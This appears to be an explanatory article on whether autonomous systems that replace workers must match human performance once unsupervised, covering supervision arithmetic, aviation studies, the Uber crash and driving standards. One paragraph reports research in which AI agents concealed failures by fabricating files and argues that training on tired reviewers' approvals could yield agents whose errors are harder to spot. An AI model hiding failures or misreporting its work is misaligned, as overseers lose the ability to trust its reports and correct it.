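# Autonomous systems that replace human labour: why they must perform at human level once nobody supervises them

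## What does it mean to take the human out of the loop?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal with little or no human intervention. Examples include driverless taxis, some warehouse robots and some of the software agents that companies use to answer customers or process documents. People usually build them to save human work, as when a taxi company no longer has to pay drivers. Taking the human out of the loop means letting the system work without anyone approving its actions or watching it.

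Taking the human out of the loop raises the standard the system has to meet. While a person checks the output, a mediocre system can still be useful, because the person will correct many of its mistakes. Once the person leaves, nobody corrects those mistakes, and the system alone has to do as well as the person, or the person and the system together, did before. The basic requirement is simple, but the details are harder to settle, including what exactly the person was doing and what counts as doing as well.

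### The autonomous pattern

Kathleen Walch and Ron Schmelzer devised a scheme that project managers use to sort AI projects. They developed it at Cognilytica, a research firm they founded, which the Project Management Institute (the professional body for project managers) acquired in September 2024. On the podcast Pondering AI, Walch says they came up with the scheme around 2018 or 2019 because people kept getting stuck on what counted as AI. She and Schmelzer thought it more useful to ask what somebody was trying to do with AI.

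Walch and Schmelzer (2024), in *Understanding the Seven Patterns of AI*, identify these patterns: tailoring a service to one individual, conversing with people, recognising things in images or sound, spotting regularities and oddities in data, predicting outcomes to support decisions, finding a good strategy by trial and error, and acting autonomously. They describe the autonomous pattern as physical or virtual agents that perceive, decide and act towards defined goals with minimal human intervention. *Patterns of AI* (2019), an episode of their podcast AI Today, used the slightly stronger phrase "minimal to no human involvement".

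According to TechTarget's *Applications of autonomous robots lead in the enterprise*, the primary value of autonomous systems is minimising human labour, especially on tasks that are dull, dirty, demeaning or expensive. Walch said more bluntly on Pondering AI that the goal of the autonomous systems pattern is "to pretty much replace the human".

In decision support, the predictive pattern in the same scheme, a model forecasts demand, estimates a financial risk or suggests a diagnosis, and a person decides what to do about it. Walch and Schmelzer write that the human "remains in control". The same model can be used for decision support or in an autonomous system. For example, a shop might use a model to score refund requests for signs of fraud. The shop has decision support if a clerk reads the score and then decides, but an autonomous system if a low score triggers the payment. The pattern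 describes how an organisation arranges its work around a model, so one can't identify it from the model's design.

Walch and Schmelzer's categories are a planning tool, not a scientific theory, and they overlap; Walch and Schmelzer note that most real applications combine several. Researchers have not agreed on related terms either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of an "AI agent". It quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses a language model directing its own processes and tool use. Neither definition specifies whether a human supervises the system. Lassiter and Bent's own definition of autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, comes closer, but a system with that capacity may still be supervised.

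### Automation is not autonomy

The refund example is worth keeping. An online shop receives requests from customers who want their money back, and for each one somebody or something has to confirm that the item came back, return it to stock and pay the customer. (Lassiter and Bent use nearly the same case to illustrate how an agent's behaviour can vary from one attempt to the next.)

The shop could write a script that pays a refund if the warehouse has scanned the parcel and the purchase is less than thirty days old. This is automation, which, according to Walch and Schmelzer, executes predefined steps, while autonomy involves perception, decision-making and adaptive action. The script cannot do much with an email that reads "the lamp arrived cracked, I've thrown it away, photo attached". An autonomous agent would read the email, look at the photo, judge whether the claim is believable and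 decide whether to pay the refund without a return.

Robotic process automation is software that copies a clerk's keystrokes and screen actions. According to TechTarget, these bots handle the repetitive work, but a person still has to deal with exceptions, changes in the process, and incomplete or unstructured information. These cases may take up most of that person's time.

A more important difference for supervision is that a person chose the script's rules beforehand and could have read them through. A badly written script will still do damage if it runs with nobody watching. But an agent judges the cracked lamp only when the case comes up, so unless somebody checks that case, no human has ever considered it.

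### In, on and out of the loop

In a podcast discussion from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Maxine Setiawan takes "loop" to mean the repeated cycle in which people develop and use an AI system. In the phrases that follow, it means only the cycle in which a system takes in a case, decides and acts.

A person in the loop approves each action. The agent reads the email about the lamp and proposes a refund, but nothing happens until a clerk agrees. A person on the loop watches while the agent pays customers by itself, and can step in. IT Revolution distinguishes the two arrangements in much the same way, and assigns the first to high-risk tasks and the second to lower-risk ones. With the person out of the loop, nobody is watching as the agent pays or refuses.

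The arrangements save quite different amounts of labour. A clerk who approves every refund may work faster than before, but the shop still needs clerk-hours in proportion to the number of requests. A clerk who monitors might cover several agents if she doesn't have to study each case, but then it is unclear how she will know when to use her veto. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and others in which some users of AI agents misunderstood when they needed to take over. The shop saves all of the clerk's time only if it removes her altogether.

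Even then, people are still involved. Red Hat's *Classifying human AI agent interaction* uses the term "human-before-the-loop" for people who design the model, label its data or set its parameters and then take no further part. Somebody at the shop may also audit last month's refunds. Neither kind of involvement stops a wrong payment as it is being made.

Having a person in the loop does not necessarily mean that a system is well supervised. In the Oxford Internet Institute discussion, Johann Laux points to empirical studies in which people trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop. This gives companies a reason to keep someone there, at least nominally, whether or not that person catches any errors.

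### Driving levels, operating domain and fallback

Carmakers have the best-known vocabulary for this. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, which the US road-safety regulator also uses. At level 0 a person does the driving. At levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both, while the driver keeps watching the road. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and lets the driver look away, but the driver has to take over when the car signals. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within set limits, and level 5 has no such limits.

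Those limits are the system's operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and kinds of task its makers designed it for. For a taxi, this might be certain districts of one city in reasonable weather. For the refund agent, it might be orders under £100, in English, from customers with no open dispute.

The other idea is fallback, meaning what happens when the system cannot continue. At level 3 the driver is the fallback, and so must stay awake and in the car. At level 4 the car has to bring itself to a safe stop, so a taxi firm can begin to do without drivers at level 4 but not at level 3. A level 4 car may still get remote assistance, which also requires labour. Fallback is easier for a refund agent, because it can hold a payment and pass the request to a clerk in the morning, whereas a car in the fast lane cannot postpone the problem in this way.

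The levels of driving automation describe who is responsible for what, not how well the car drives. A car that drives with nobody ready to take over is still level 4, rather than level 3, if it drives badly. Judging whether it drives well enough requires separate evidence about its driving.

### "Ultimately in control"

Writers who promote autonomous systems have some reservations about removing people. Walch and Schmelzer's autonomous pattern covers both systems that operate fully independently and those that people supervise from "on the loop", and they advise project managers to let AI act "while keeping humans ultimately in control". This advice is hard to reconcile with the goal of almost entirely replacing the human. More recently, in *The New AI Standard*, Walch (2026) argues that AI can inform decisions but that people must interpret its outputs and remain accountable for the consequences.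 She wants organisations to specify where human judgement is mandatory.

Whether this is a contradiction depends on what "control" covers. If it means that somebody sets the agent's objectives, can switch it off and answers for the results, the shop can replace its clerks and keep control. If it means that somebody interprets each output before it takes effect, the shop has gone back to decision support and kept most of the labour. Walch's 2026 piece is closer to the stricter meaning, though much of it concerns AI as an aid to project work, where a person would be making the decisions anyway. A manager can likewise be "accountable" for every refund without seeing any of them, but that doesn't help catch the wrong ones.

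In Pondering AI's *Critical Planning with Ron Schmelzer and Kathleen Walch*, a later part of the 2024 interview, Walch says that nobody can ever "set it and forget it" with AI, because models decay and their input data change, so somebody has to keep monitoring and retraining them. That seems right, so an organisation hardly ever saves all the labour. But maintaining a system from month to month takes much less work than watching each thing it does, and only watching each action stops an error before it takes effect.

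### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for a human-level standard runs as follows.

1. The purpose of an autonomous system is to save human labour.
2. It saves that labour only if people stop doing the work and also stop watching it.
3. When nobody is watching, every error the system makes takes effect.
4. The people who depend on the work should not get worse results than they got before.
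5. So the system must, by itself, do at least as well as the person, or the person and machine together, did before.

Proponents tend to leave the fourth step unspoken, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. All of the first four are open to challenge.

Autonomous systems are not always installed to save labour. Information Today's *Patterns and Predictions in AI Technology* (2024) lists this as one objective among others. A shop might install an agent to answer customers overnight, when no clerk ever did, so there is no earlier human performance to match. The argument for requiring human-level performance applies where a machine takes over work that people were already doing.

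Supervision is a matter of degree. A clerk who checks one refund in twenty costs the shop very little, but nobody checks the other nineteen, so the system must still handle those as well as a person would. The section "How much labour is saved when the machine still needs help?" covers the evidence on how much the remaining human help reduces the labour saved.

It is almost a truism that errors take effect when checking stops, but organisations still overlook it. Rework's *The Risk Gradient Across AI Patterns*, a software vendor's guide, describes systems that extract records from documents while a person spot-checks a sample. The guide says most companies keep the spot-check, but when one drops it, often because of cost, extraction errors become database errors. It gives no figures, so this is only an illustration. Walch gives the example of Air Canada, which lost a small claims case after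 its website chatbot gave wrong answers.

In some settings, nobody can check the system's output. AIhub's *Robust human organizations lessons for artificial intelligence research and application* (2019) describes a hypothetical police force that makes face recognition reliable by having people check every alarm. It then describes a lone officer with the same software in his body camera, who has no time to check an alarm because he is facing somebody he believes to be armed.

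Some errors can be corrected after they take effect. If the agent wrongly refuses to pay a customer, she will probably complain, and the shop can pay her then. But a customer it wrongly pays will probably keep quiet, so the shop is unlikely to learn of that mistake through complaints. The section "What was the human contributing?" covers how many errors a person watching the system actually stops. If that person stops hardly any in a particular job, removing them does little harm.

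The step about not accepting worse results is a value judgement. A shop may sensibly accept more wrong refunds in exchange for a smaller wage bill, since the money is its own. But a pedestrian hasn't agreed to such a trade with a taxi firm, nor has a patient with a hospital's software supplier. The premise is strongest where the harm falls on people who don't share in the saving, or where nobody would notice it for a long time. Code.mil's *AI autonomy continuum play*, guidance for software teams in US defence, advises against AI agents in high-consequence work where errors may cause material harm and are difficult to detect. The word "before" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to an average clerk, the best one, or one who already had good software. "Which human must the machine match?" covers that choice.

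An unsupervised system must perform at least as well as the human it replaces, and that has to include dependability and consistency as well as average skill. "Why is a good average not enough?" explains why. A standard is also of little use unless somebody can check it, and "How can anyone show that the standard is met?" discusses how. The sections after that cover actual cases from cars, medical AI and software agents.

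Suppose the refund agent gets 40 of every 1,000 requests wrong, and the clerk who reviews its proposals catches 30 of those errors. The other 10 affect customers and the shop. If the shop removes the clerk and changes nothing else, all 40 will. To leave everyone as well off as before, the agent has to cut its errors on the same requests from 40 to 10 before the shop removes the clerk.

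## What was the human contributing?

The refund clerk stops 30 wrong decisions, which is the easiest part of her work to count. She also handles requests that fit no category, such as one from a customer whose bank has closed the card he paid with. If forty people complain in one week about cracks in the same model of lamp, she may realise that the shop should stop selling it, even though all forty refunds were correct. When the payment system breaks down on a Saturday, she writes down the customers' names and pays them on Monday.

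All of this work disappears with the clerk unless somebody builds it into the machine or gives it to another person. Her job description would probably mention only the checking, so an organisation first has to find out what the person actually did. Some of the most detailed attempts at this come from aviation. Catching errors is the easiest part to measure.

### The supervision arithmetic

Let e be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, and c the catch rate, which is the share of those errors that a supervising person notices and corrects in time. The share of cases in which an error gets through is then

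e × (1 − c)

If e is 2% and c is 90%, errors get through in 0.2% of cases. Without the supervisor, c is zero and the full 2% take effect. To keep the result the same, the machine has to cut its own error rate to 0.2%, a tenth of what it was. In general, it has to cut its error rate by a factor of 1/(1 − c). The refund clerk caught 30 errors out of 40, a catch rate of 75%, so her shop needs an agent that makes a quarter as many errors.

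| Catch rate | Errors that get through in 10,000 cases, if e is 2% | How many times less often the machine must err alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1 |
| 50% | 100 | 2 |
| 75% | 50 | 4 |
| 90% | 20 | 10 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |

An agent must be far more reliable to replace an excellent supervisor than a good one. A shop that believes its clerk catches 90% of errors, when she catches 99%, will accept an agent that errs ten times too often. The two rates are also hard to tell apart. A thousand cases contain only about 20 errors, and a clerk who catches 90% on average will catch all 20 about one time in eight.

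Supervisors also make mistakes of their own. Let f be the share of the machine's correct results that the supervisor changes into wrong ones. The total error rate is now

e × (1 − c) + f × (1 − e)

If f is 0.5%, the total in the first example rises from 0.2% to 0.69%, and a machine on its own only has to cut its error rate to about a third to match that total. Supervision does more harm than good if f × (1 − e) is greater than e × c, which in this example means f above about 1.8%. If the machine improves until e is 0.2% and c stays the same, the threshold drops to about 0.18%. A supervisor who was useful with the old machine could therefore be harmful with the new one, even if they supervise just as well as before.

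The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the clerk catches 18 errors that would have cost £10 each and misses two that cost £500 each. She has caught 90% of the errors but saved the shop only £180 out of £1,180, or about 15%. The formula also leaves out everything she does besides checking.

### What pilots do on ordinary flights

Analysts find human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and some people cite this as a reason to remove pilots from aircraft. In a NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) object that the figure covers only flights that ended in accidents. The industry collects far less data about flights on which the crew dealt with a problem and landed normally. Holbrook and colleagues compare this with a mistake Allied planners nearly made in the Second World War, when they wanted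 to armour aircraft where the returning ones had bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back.

Holbrook and colleagues cite a working group on flight-deck automation, which found that crews must deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights. They also put the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet passenger flight at two in ten million. Ten million flights would therefore include roughly two million on which the crew dealt with a malfunction, and two fatal accidents. If one in 100,000 of those interventions prevented a fatal accident, crews would have prevented 20. Nobody knows the real fraction. Many of the malfunctions are presumably minor, and a machine could handle some of them. But the 80% figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent, so it can't show that flying would be safer without pilots.

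The researchers interviewed 21 airline pilots and 12 air traffic controllers about specific events in their routine work. Pilots described preparing an alternative plan before they needed one, or listening to other crews on the radio for signs of trouble ahead. Some had reported a bird strike over a shared frequency, which warned the aircraft behind them but did not help their own flight. Nine of the controllers said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specified. These are self-reports, and the controllers had just attended a presentation on resilience, which may have influenced their answers.

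The researchers also looked for this sort of behaviour in flight recordings. They took 500 flights that were going too fast at 1,000 feet during descent and 500 that were not, and trained a model to recognise the conditions that lead to excess speed. They then searched the uneventful flights for cases where the model's risk score rose and then fell. On one flight, the selected speed was unusually high for that stage of the descent. After the crew lowered it, the nose came up slightly, the aircraft slowed and the score dropped, a correction that a database of accidents would not record.

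Written procedures would be a poor substitute for such observations. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than ten million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% stayed fully within the height and course limits of the published arrival routes. The reasons are unclear, though avoiding bad weather may be one. At Barcelona, the researchers examined where the crews of 980 departing aircraft tested their rudder and other control surfaces, which the rules let pilots do when they choose. Almost half did it at the same turn on the way to the runway, where they could probably see how long they would have to wait. Programmers could easily give a machine this habit, but they would first have to know about it.

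The study is evidence that pilots work to prevent accidents, and that manuals and accident records describe this work poorly. It doesn't estimate how many accidents pilots prevent, so it can't be used to set a value for c.

### Removing one pilot for part of the flight

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one of the two pilots sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study whether this could be as safe as keeping both pilots on duty. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines literature reviews, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

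In the A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In the A350 experiments, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together. However, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. The resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so this is weak evidence of how crews would handle a fire that woke the resting pilot.

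A second pilot also helps just by being there. In an older simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, and the project found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation. A sleeping pilot is much less help, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking, while a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves a person 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on a mask.

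Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main obstacles were detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, replacing the checks that pilots make on each other's actions, and grogginess after waking. This does not show that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. The researchers did not get details of the manufacturers' planned systems, and they warn that the A320 experiment had few participants. But those who want to remove the second pilot have to show that it is safe, and so far they haven't. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), a trade press report, EASA needs further research and new cockpit technology before it can recommend going ahead. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety.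 The commissioned study is better evidence because the jobs of IFALPA's members are at stake.

Some of these problems would disappear without pilots, since a machine doesn't get tired. The need for cross-checks would remain, because an automatic system flying alone could also choose the wrong airport, and nobody would be there to notice.

An earlier NASA proposal for domestic flights with a single pilot shows how much work there is to hand over, because it replaced the first officer with automation and two people on the ground. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues had onboard automation enter data, help with checklists and validate inputs. A dispatcher looking after many flights at once would give the advice that a captain now gets from the first officer, and a pilot on the ground would join only when needed,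 such as during an engine fire.

### How well do people watch machines?

The arithmetic implies a high standard only if the supervisor catches most errors. According to an old argument, people who watch a reliable machine catch few of its errors. If so, removing the supervisors would let few additional errors through.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed industrial plants and flight decks where a machine handles routine control and a human operator is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. She cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing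 what they are.

Even an alert operator may be unable to judge what the machine is doing. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can at best judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She also described a study in which results were worse with a computer's help, because the operator went on making the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer.

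Taking over is difficult too. Skills fade when people don't use them, and a person usually has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has very little information to act on. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, found in a 2017 follow-up, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, that more than three decades of research and experience had still not resolved these problems.

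Suppose the machine errs in 2% of cases and a bored supervisor catches only 10% of the errors. The error rate with her is then 1.8%, and removing her raises it only to 2%. If she also spoils 0.5% of the correct results, the supervised error rate is 2.29%, so removing her lowers it to 2%. On these figures, the company could remove her without first improving the machine.

This argument is convincing for somebody whose only job is to watch, but less so for people who take part in the work. Bainbridge herself noted that manual operators notice abnormal readings on the things they look at to control the plant, though they may miss changes elsewhere. A pilot who responds to a malfunction warning or plans a diversion isn't looking at a quiet display for hours, and neither is a clerk who reads each email.

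A low catch rate also doesn't show that the machine is good enough. Suppose clerks used to do the whole job and got 0.5% of requests wrong. The shop then switched to an agent that gets 2% wrong, with a clerk checking its work who catches hardly any of the errors. Customers already face nearly four times as many errors as before the switch, and removing the clerk would barely change that.

### The Uber test car

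On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had an operator in the driver's seat who was there to watch the road and the system.

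The European Transport Safety Council's summary, *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*, reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It could not settle what she was, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that it did not identify her as a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely. The operator was watching a video on her phone. Transport Topics reported that an investigator at the NTSB's hearing said the operator had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five, so she was looking down throughout the time between the car's first detection of Herzberg and its recognition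 of the danger.

An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to the NTSB finding quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause. It listed Uber's failure to deal adequately with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seems to be working, as one of the contributing factors. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, thinks the board ranked these causes in the wrong order. The car had already completed the same test route 72 times without trouble, and he argues that after that her loss of vigilance was inevitable. She still chose to watch a video, but Uber could have expected that some operator eventually would.

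Uber had also made the car more dependent on the operator. It had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and prevented immediate emergency braking. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reports that the crash did not happen in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations. Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, according to Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). After the crash, it went back to two and enabled automatic emergency stops.

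The car would still have hit Herzberg with no operator aboard, so none of this justifies having run it without one. A single crash also cannot show how often operators catch the system's errors, because that would require a count of the cases where they intervened in time.

### Approving what an agent does

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to software agents. The plant operator loses concentration because nothing happens, whereas people who oversee agents often get so many permission requests that they stop reading what they approve. Agents also produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who get less practice at the work become worse at judging it.

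If they are right, the catch rate falls over time even if the agent stays the same. A shop that found in January that its clerk caught 75% of errors couldn't rely on that figure in December.

Mitchell and colleagues hypothesise that training could make this worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and a tired person is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count such approvals as successes, training could produce agents whose errors are harder to spot. The paper also cites research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files.

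Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that reviews other people's research, some of it only loosely related to supervision. One study, for example, measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that somebody using a search engine only has to evaluate what it returns, while somebody overseeing an agent has to follow a plan as the agent carries it out. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to oversee agents. They also consider the objection that better agents will make oversight unnecessary, and answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. That dispute is about e, the agent's own error rate, so studying the overseers won't settle it.

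They suggest that an organisation plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This gives a direct estimate of c, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. All of these measures take working time, so they reduce the saving the agent was supposed to bring.

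### Why partial supervision can be worse than either extreme

Suppose an attentive driver makes 10 dangerous errors over some distance, and engineers could build a car that makes the same number with nobody supervising it. A company instead builds a cheaper car that makes 100 and expects a human supervisor to catch 95 of them. That would leave only five, so this looks like the safest option. But if the supervisor catches only half, 50 remain, five times as many as with either alternative. These numbers are invented, but a company might choose partial supervision in good faith for this reason and get a bad result.

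The problem is that the designers rely on the person while the person relies on the machine. In Tempe, Uber held back emergency braking because an operator was in the car, and the operator looked away from the road because the car was driving itself. In an ordinary car, she would have had to watch the road to steer. If Uber had planned for an empty seat, it could hardly have justified holding back emergency braking.

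Improving the machine doesn't necessarily improve the overall result. If its error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, but its supervisor relaxes and catches only 50% of its errors instead of 90%, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 0.2% to 0.25%.

Swapping the roles avoids much of this. With Volvo's emergency braking, the person drives and the machine watches for danger, which it can do long after a person would have lost concentration. However, this saves no labour, because somebody still has to drive.

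Where a machine does the main work, Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly things go wrong. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop by itself. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the machine needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, the system shouldn't be built. A person can usefully take over if there are several minutes to work out what is happening. Uber's car identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, which left no time for a handover. A refund request can wait for a clerk, but she won't see refunds that the agent wrongly pays without asking her unless she also checks requests it didn't pass on.

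## Which human must the machine match?

Suppose the refund shop tests a new agent and finds that it gets 15 of every 1,000 requests wrong. Whether this counts as human-level performance is undefined until the shop names a comparator, meaning the person, group or human-machine team whose results set the standard.

### One agent and four comparators

The shop could reasonably choose any of these comparators. The error rates are invented.

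| Comparator | Wrong decisions per 1,000 requests | Does an agent with 15 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The average clerk | 20 | Yes |
| A rested and attentive clerk | 12 | No |
| The shop's best clerk | 6 | No |
| A clerk checking the old agent's proposals | 10 | No |

The same clerks can be attentive at some times and not at others, so their average error rate is higher than their rate when attentive. Suppose they are attentive for 80% of requests and get 12 per 1,000 wrong. For the other 20% they are tired, distracted or hung over, and get 52 per 1,000 wrong. Their average is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 52 = 20 errors per 1,000, and more than half of the errors come from a fifth of the requests. The agent does much better than a tired clerk and slightly worse than an attentive one. It therefore beats the average, although the clerks would have been the better choice for 80% of requests.

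The case for a human-level standard rested on the premise that the people who depend on the work should not get worse results than before. That premise alone requires the machine to match only the average clerk, because customers got decisions from tired clerks as well as attentive ones. Requiring it to match the attentive clerk needs a further reason, such as that customers were always entitled to attention. The stricter standard is easier to justify for driving than for refunds, where it may seem fussy. The average driver's record includes drunk drivers, and it would be odd to give a taxi company credit for driving more safely than they do.

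An agent should be compared with the shop's best clerk on the cases that already go to her. If the shop sends her every disputed claim over £500, an agent that takes over those claims has to match her. Holding the agent to her standard on every case would demand more than the shop ever offered, since she could not handle them all herself. However, a shortage of experts doesn't excuse software from meeting that standard, because the shop can copy software as often as it likes.

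It is easy to overlook the clerk and the old agent working together as a comparator. The clerk lets through 10 of the old agent's 40 errors. The new agent is far better than the old one and better than an average clerk working alone, yet errors would rise by half if it replaced the pair. A shop that never bought the old agent could therefore improve its service by installing the new one, but a shop that already uses the pair could not. Drivers also often work with automated systems, so a new driverless taxi arguably ought to match a person driving a new car with automatic emergency braking.

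Whichever comparator the shop picks, it has to compare results on the same work. If the agent handles only orders under £100, the clerks' overall error rate is the wrong figure because it includes the difficult disputes. Some medical trials avoid choosing a comparator by fixing an accuracy threshold in advance (see "Does medical AI meet it when no clinician checks the result?").

### Britain's careful and competent driver

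Section 2 of the British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make the vehicles' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without the vehicles.

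British law already applies much the same standard to people. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

The standard for machines is not yet in operation, and the government's legislation website still marks section 2 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The Department for Transport published a draft statement in June 2026 in its public consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department still has to analyse the replies and Parliament has to approve the final text, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade body techUK's account of its own response. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement takes effect. In its earlier *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the department aimed for the necessary secondary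 legislation by the second half of 2027.

Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In 2022 the Commissions recommended letting the transport secretary decide. The 2026 draft sets a minimum of safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport considers this stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or drunk.

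It is still unclear who counts as a careful and competent driver. The department commissioned six workshops in which members of the public mostly described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark. For cars that keep themselves in lane, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That driver is closer to the shop's best clerk than to an ordinary clerk on a good day. Two regulators could therefore use the same phrase and demand quite different performance.

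The British draft lists behaviours, such as keeping control of the vehicle, responding to hazards and adapting to the weather, and avoids numbers. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as those drivers. But a car that signals correctly and slows down in rain might still occasionally fail to recognise a pedestrian. A list based on good human driving may also leave out abilities so basic that nobody thinks to mention them. The department acknowledges that automated vehicles may bring different risks from human drivers.

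The Act's other aim is that roads should be safer than they would otherwise be, a standard that changes over time. In January 2026 the government set a target of cutting road deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If better roads and better-equipped human drivers achieved most of that cut, a driverless car that only matched the drivers of 2024 would make the roads of 2035 more dangerous.

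### The UN rules

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree common vehicle rules, voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. According to the Department for Transport, the draft requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The draft describes this standard as a general concept.

The global rules for driverless vehicles, draft Regulation No. 185, will remain a draft until the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told governments that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. A UN official also gives the date as January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*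 (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in roughly a month.

The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that treaty. They voted for the same rules under a separate agreement, which gives each country more discretion. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country is expected to start a process for putting all or part of the rules into national law. A country that concludes it cannot do so has to explain why in writing.

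The rules also give manufacturers some say in which human driver their vehicles are compared with. A proposed change to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver. They could use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or a combination, with no presumption that any one approach is better. This flexibility makes sense for vehicles as different as a motorway lorry and a city taxi, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to choose a driver their vehicles can beat, so the regulator has to examine the choice of driver as well as the result.

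*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an older and narrower rule, is more specific. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a driver who takes over on request. While active, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another.

The regulation provides two driver models for deciding which crashes are preventable in three types of motorway event, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre. The car must avoid the crashes that the models classify as preventable. This largely settles which human the car must match, but only for those motorway events. Many more situations arise on city streets, and somebody would have to decide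 what a careful driver could have done in each.

### Germany's positive balance of risks

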